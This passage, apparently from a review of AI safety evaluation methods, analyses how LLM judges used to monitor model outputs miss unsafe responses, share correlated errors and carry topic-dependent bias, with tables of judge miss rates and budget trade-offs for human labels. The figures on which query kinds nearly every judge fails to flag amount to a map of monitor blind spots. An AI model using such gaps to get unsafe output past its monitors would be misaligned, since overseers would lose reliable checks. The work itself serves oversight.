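The filtering makes these results worse than they would be on ordinary outputs. One judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless response in the set, so any similar judge was bound to do badly. The labels also counted a response as harmful if the model complied with the request, even if the content was useless. A judge designed to look for usable harm would disagree with those labels. The study is good evidence about flagged responses from adversarial tests, which produce many published safety results, and weaker evidence about everything else.

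Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, didn't filter in this way. Their Chinese-language benchmark, published in September, had seven specialised safety judges assess 35,508 responses to disguised harmful queries. Excluding disputed cases, the reference labels marked 20.1% of the responses as unsafe. The last column below combines each judge's two rates into the share of responses it would have reported as unsafe.

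| Judge | Unsafe responses flagged | Safe responses flagged | Share of all responses it would report as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 22.7% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 45.4% | 6.8% | 14.6% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 15.2% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 7.1% |

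Five of the seven judges err in the same direction, making the target models look safer than they are. PolyGuard is a real example of a strict second judge. Adding it to the other six would move their average from 14% to 21%, which is almost exactly right, but only because its false alarms happen to offset the harm that the others missed. With a different mix of responses, these errors would no longer cancel out. PolyGuard flagged safe responses more often than unsafe ones, so on this benchmark a response it passed was more likely to be unsafe (31%) than one it flagged (14%).

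For two of the 21 kinds of query, each of the seven judges missed at least 73% of the unsafe responses, and for one of them at least 86%. These two kinds produced about a quarter of all unsafe responses, and no weighting of the seven judges could make up for the misses. The reference labels may hide further shared errors because they come mainly from three large models. Experts checked only a fifth of the cases where those three agreed, so most mistakes that all three made would have been recorded in the benchmark as correct labels.

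#### Whether the bias keeps its direction

A judge's bias can change with what it is judging. Keeman and Keeman compared their three judges with one psychologist on 173 messages and found these biases. A positive number means the judge was more lenient than the psychologist.

| What the judge rated | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of a crisis (about 11 messages) | −0.11 | −0.40 | +1.89 | +0.26 |
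| Safety of advice (about 24) | −0.75 | −1.04 | −0.04 | −0.56 |
| Keeping boundaries (about 109) | −0.64 | −0.53 | +0.49 | −0.10 |

The last column isn't the mean of the other three, perhaps because not every judge scored every message. On boundaries, opposite biases largely cancel. On advice, all three judges are stricter than the psychologist, and so is their average. On crises, one lenient judge pulls the average up. Keeman and Keeman, who offer their own judge as the remedy, conclude that averaging is unsafe here. Their results support a milder conclusion, since the average was never the furthest from the psychologist and was the closest on boundaries. The figure of +1.89 comes from only about 11 messages, though Gemini 2.5 Flash was also lenient on the full set, where it marked 9.7% of crisis responses as failures, compared with 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

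A judge's bias measured on one kind of output may have the opposite sign on another, and subtracting it would then make the result worse. Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab, tested judges on 2,904 coding sessions, many with failures such as exposed passwords or unwanted deletions. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to be among the more severe judges in that test, though an overseer might conclude from other kinds of output that it is lenient.

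Models from different companies can also share a pattern of bias across topics. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models and 247 people in the UK to rate the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotypes from 1 to 5. On average, the models' ratings were only 0.11 points lower than people's, but the difference ranged by topic from 0.31 points lower to 0.15 higher. The models underrated the harm of stereotypes about topics such as income and religion, and overrated the harm of those about gender. Some companies' models gave harsher ratings than others, but after adjusting for that, the pattern across topics was much the same. A panel of models from several companies would therefore still have this pattern of bias.

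Some of these differences concern standards more than errors. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that six judges agreed more about violence than about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it at all. Human raters differ too, and in *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study of responses to mental-health crises, the direction of a judge's bias depended on which rater was the reference.

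### Whether safety evaluations report shared errors

No published safety evaluation seems to report the correlation between its judges' errors. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead gives the correlation between its judges' verdicts, which mixes shared errors with shared correct answers. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had two judges and three people score 80 samples and reports how well each pair agreed. Those scores were also enough to calculate the error correlation.

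The closest measurement on safety data is in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026). A majority vote of six small open-weight judges wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless items, compared with the 8.6% expected if their errors were independent.

### Checks that need no answer key

Without labels, an overseer can still learn from disagreement, because two judges that disagree can't both be right. If they give different pass-or-fail verdicts on 26 of 100 transcripts, they made at least 26 errors between them, so at least one has an error rate of 13% or more. Similarly, the strict judge's average gap of one point implies that at least one judge has a bias of about half a point or more. Neither calculation shows which judge is at fault.

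*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this into a general test. The overseer sets a standard, such as being right on more than half of the items of each kind, and checks both judges against every possible answer key. If no key lets both judges meet the standard, at least one of them falls short, whatever the true answers are.

In the paper's example, GPT-4 and a human panel grade 25 pairs of answers as "first better", "second better" or "tie". The stated conclusion, that no answer key would allow both graders to pass, is wrong. A key with 6 pairs marked "first better", 14 "second better" and 5 "tie" is consistent with the recorded grades. Under that key, GPT-4 is right on 5, 10 and 5 of them, respectively, and the panel on 4, 14 and 3. The principle is sound, but the example shows how weak the test can be, since the graders disagreed on 9 of the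 25 pairs and could still both have met the standard.

Contradictions can expose some errors that two judges share, even though agreement proves nothing in this kind of test. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and show them to each judge separately. A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two judges each accept both, they share an error, which can be counted without knowing which claim is true. Suppose two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The check proves that they share an error in at least 6% of pairs. In the other 4 pairs, at least one judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which the check can't distinguish from a correct answer.

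On three of Gorbett and colleagues' datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. The check could prove only that 2% to 11% were false. The researchers also show that unlabelled verdicts alone can't give a useful upper limit, because every claim that both judges accept could be false.

For a safety evaluation, an overseer could ask in separate calls whether a response is harmful and whether it is harmless. This would catch a judge that tends to say yes to everything, but not the strict judge, which would consistently answer "harmful" and "not harmless". Rewording can also miss a judge whose errors are consistent. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the advice into five other languages, Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts matched about 80% of the time, so some of them must have been wrong. GPT-4o mini's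 verdicts matched every time, but only because it gave every response the same verdict.

### What to buy with a given budget

Suppose the overseer has judge 1's scores for 100 transcripts and can make one improvement. They could add judge 2, have judge 1 score 100 more transcripts, or pay people to label 25 of the transcripts, chosen at random, and subtract judge 1's average error on those 25 from its overall average score. The labels would cost $125 at the price of $5 per judgement in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026). For some behaviours, the overseer could instead write an exact check, such as a program that determines from the logs whether an agent deleted a file. The table gives the mean squared error of the average score, assuming that the labels are accurate and that the exact check covers half of the transcripts.

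| Purchase | Neither judge biased | Only judge 1 half a point too high | Both judges half a point too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (judge 1 alone) | 0.010 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Judge 2, best weights | 0.009 | 0.399 | 0.259 |
| Judge 2, plain average | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| 100 more transcripts | 0.005 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| 25 human labels | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Exact check on half | 0.005 | 0.068 | 0.068 |

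Buying labels is the only option that removes the bias whatever its source. The error of 0.030 that remains is entirely noise (1/25 − 1/100), so correcting judge 1 makes the result worse if that judge's bias is below 0.14. An overseer who finds no clear bias in the 25 labels may get a more accurate result by leaving the scores uncorrected.

Averaging the same 25 labels without judge 1 would give a larger error, 0.068, because the transcripts' true values vary more than judge 1's errors do. With judge 2 instead of judge 1, the error would be 0.12, so the overseer would do better to discard the judge and average the labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected judge beats human labels alone in some conditions and not in others.

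Once the overseer has labels, they can value the second judge by how many more labels would reduce the error equally. In the running example, adding judge 2 lowers the error from 0.030 to about 0.027, after allowing for the uncertainty in its weight. About two more labels would do the same, so judge 2 is worth roughly $10. At the average correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured on other tasks, a judge this noisy would help less than one more label, and the error in estimating its weight would cancel the gain.

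According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the share of the budget spent on labels should equal the share of the remaining uncertainty that comes from correcting the judge. In the paper's own data, with 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, about 90% of the uncertainty came from the correction, and the best number of labels would have been about 170. The proportion is similar in the running example, where, with 1,000 transcripts and 50 labels, the correction contributes about 0.019 to the variance and the choice of transcripts about 0.002.

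When experts disagree, as they do in *Between Help and Harm*, using labels from a single rater replaces the judge's bias with the rater's. Labels are also scarce for rare dangerous behaviour, since 25 random transcripts may include none of it. An exact check doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, but it works only for behaviour that leaves a definite trace.

If the overseer can get neither labels nor an exact check, adding a second judge and taking a plain average is a reasonable hedge against bias in the first. This cuts the error from 0.260 to 0.083 if only the first judge is biased, and raises it slightly if both share the bias. Among Keeman and Keeman's judges, pairing Gemini 2.5 Flash with either of the others would have been a good hedge for ratings of boundaries. For ratings of advice, pairing GPT-5.4 mini with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have left a bias of about −0.9.
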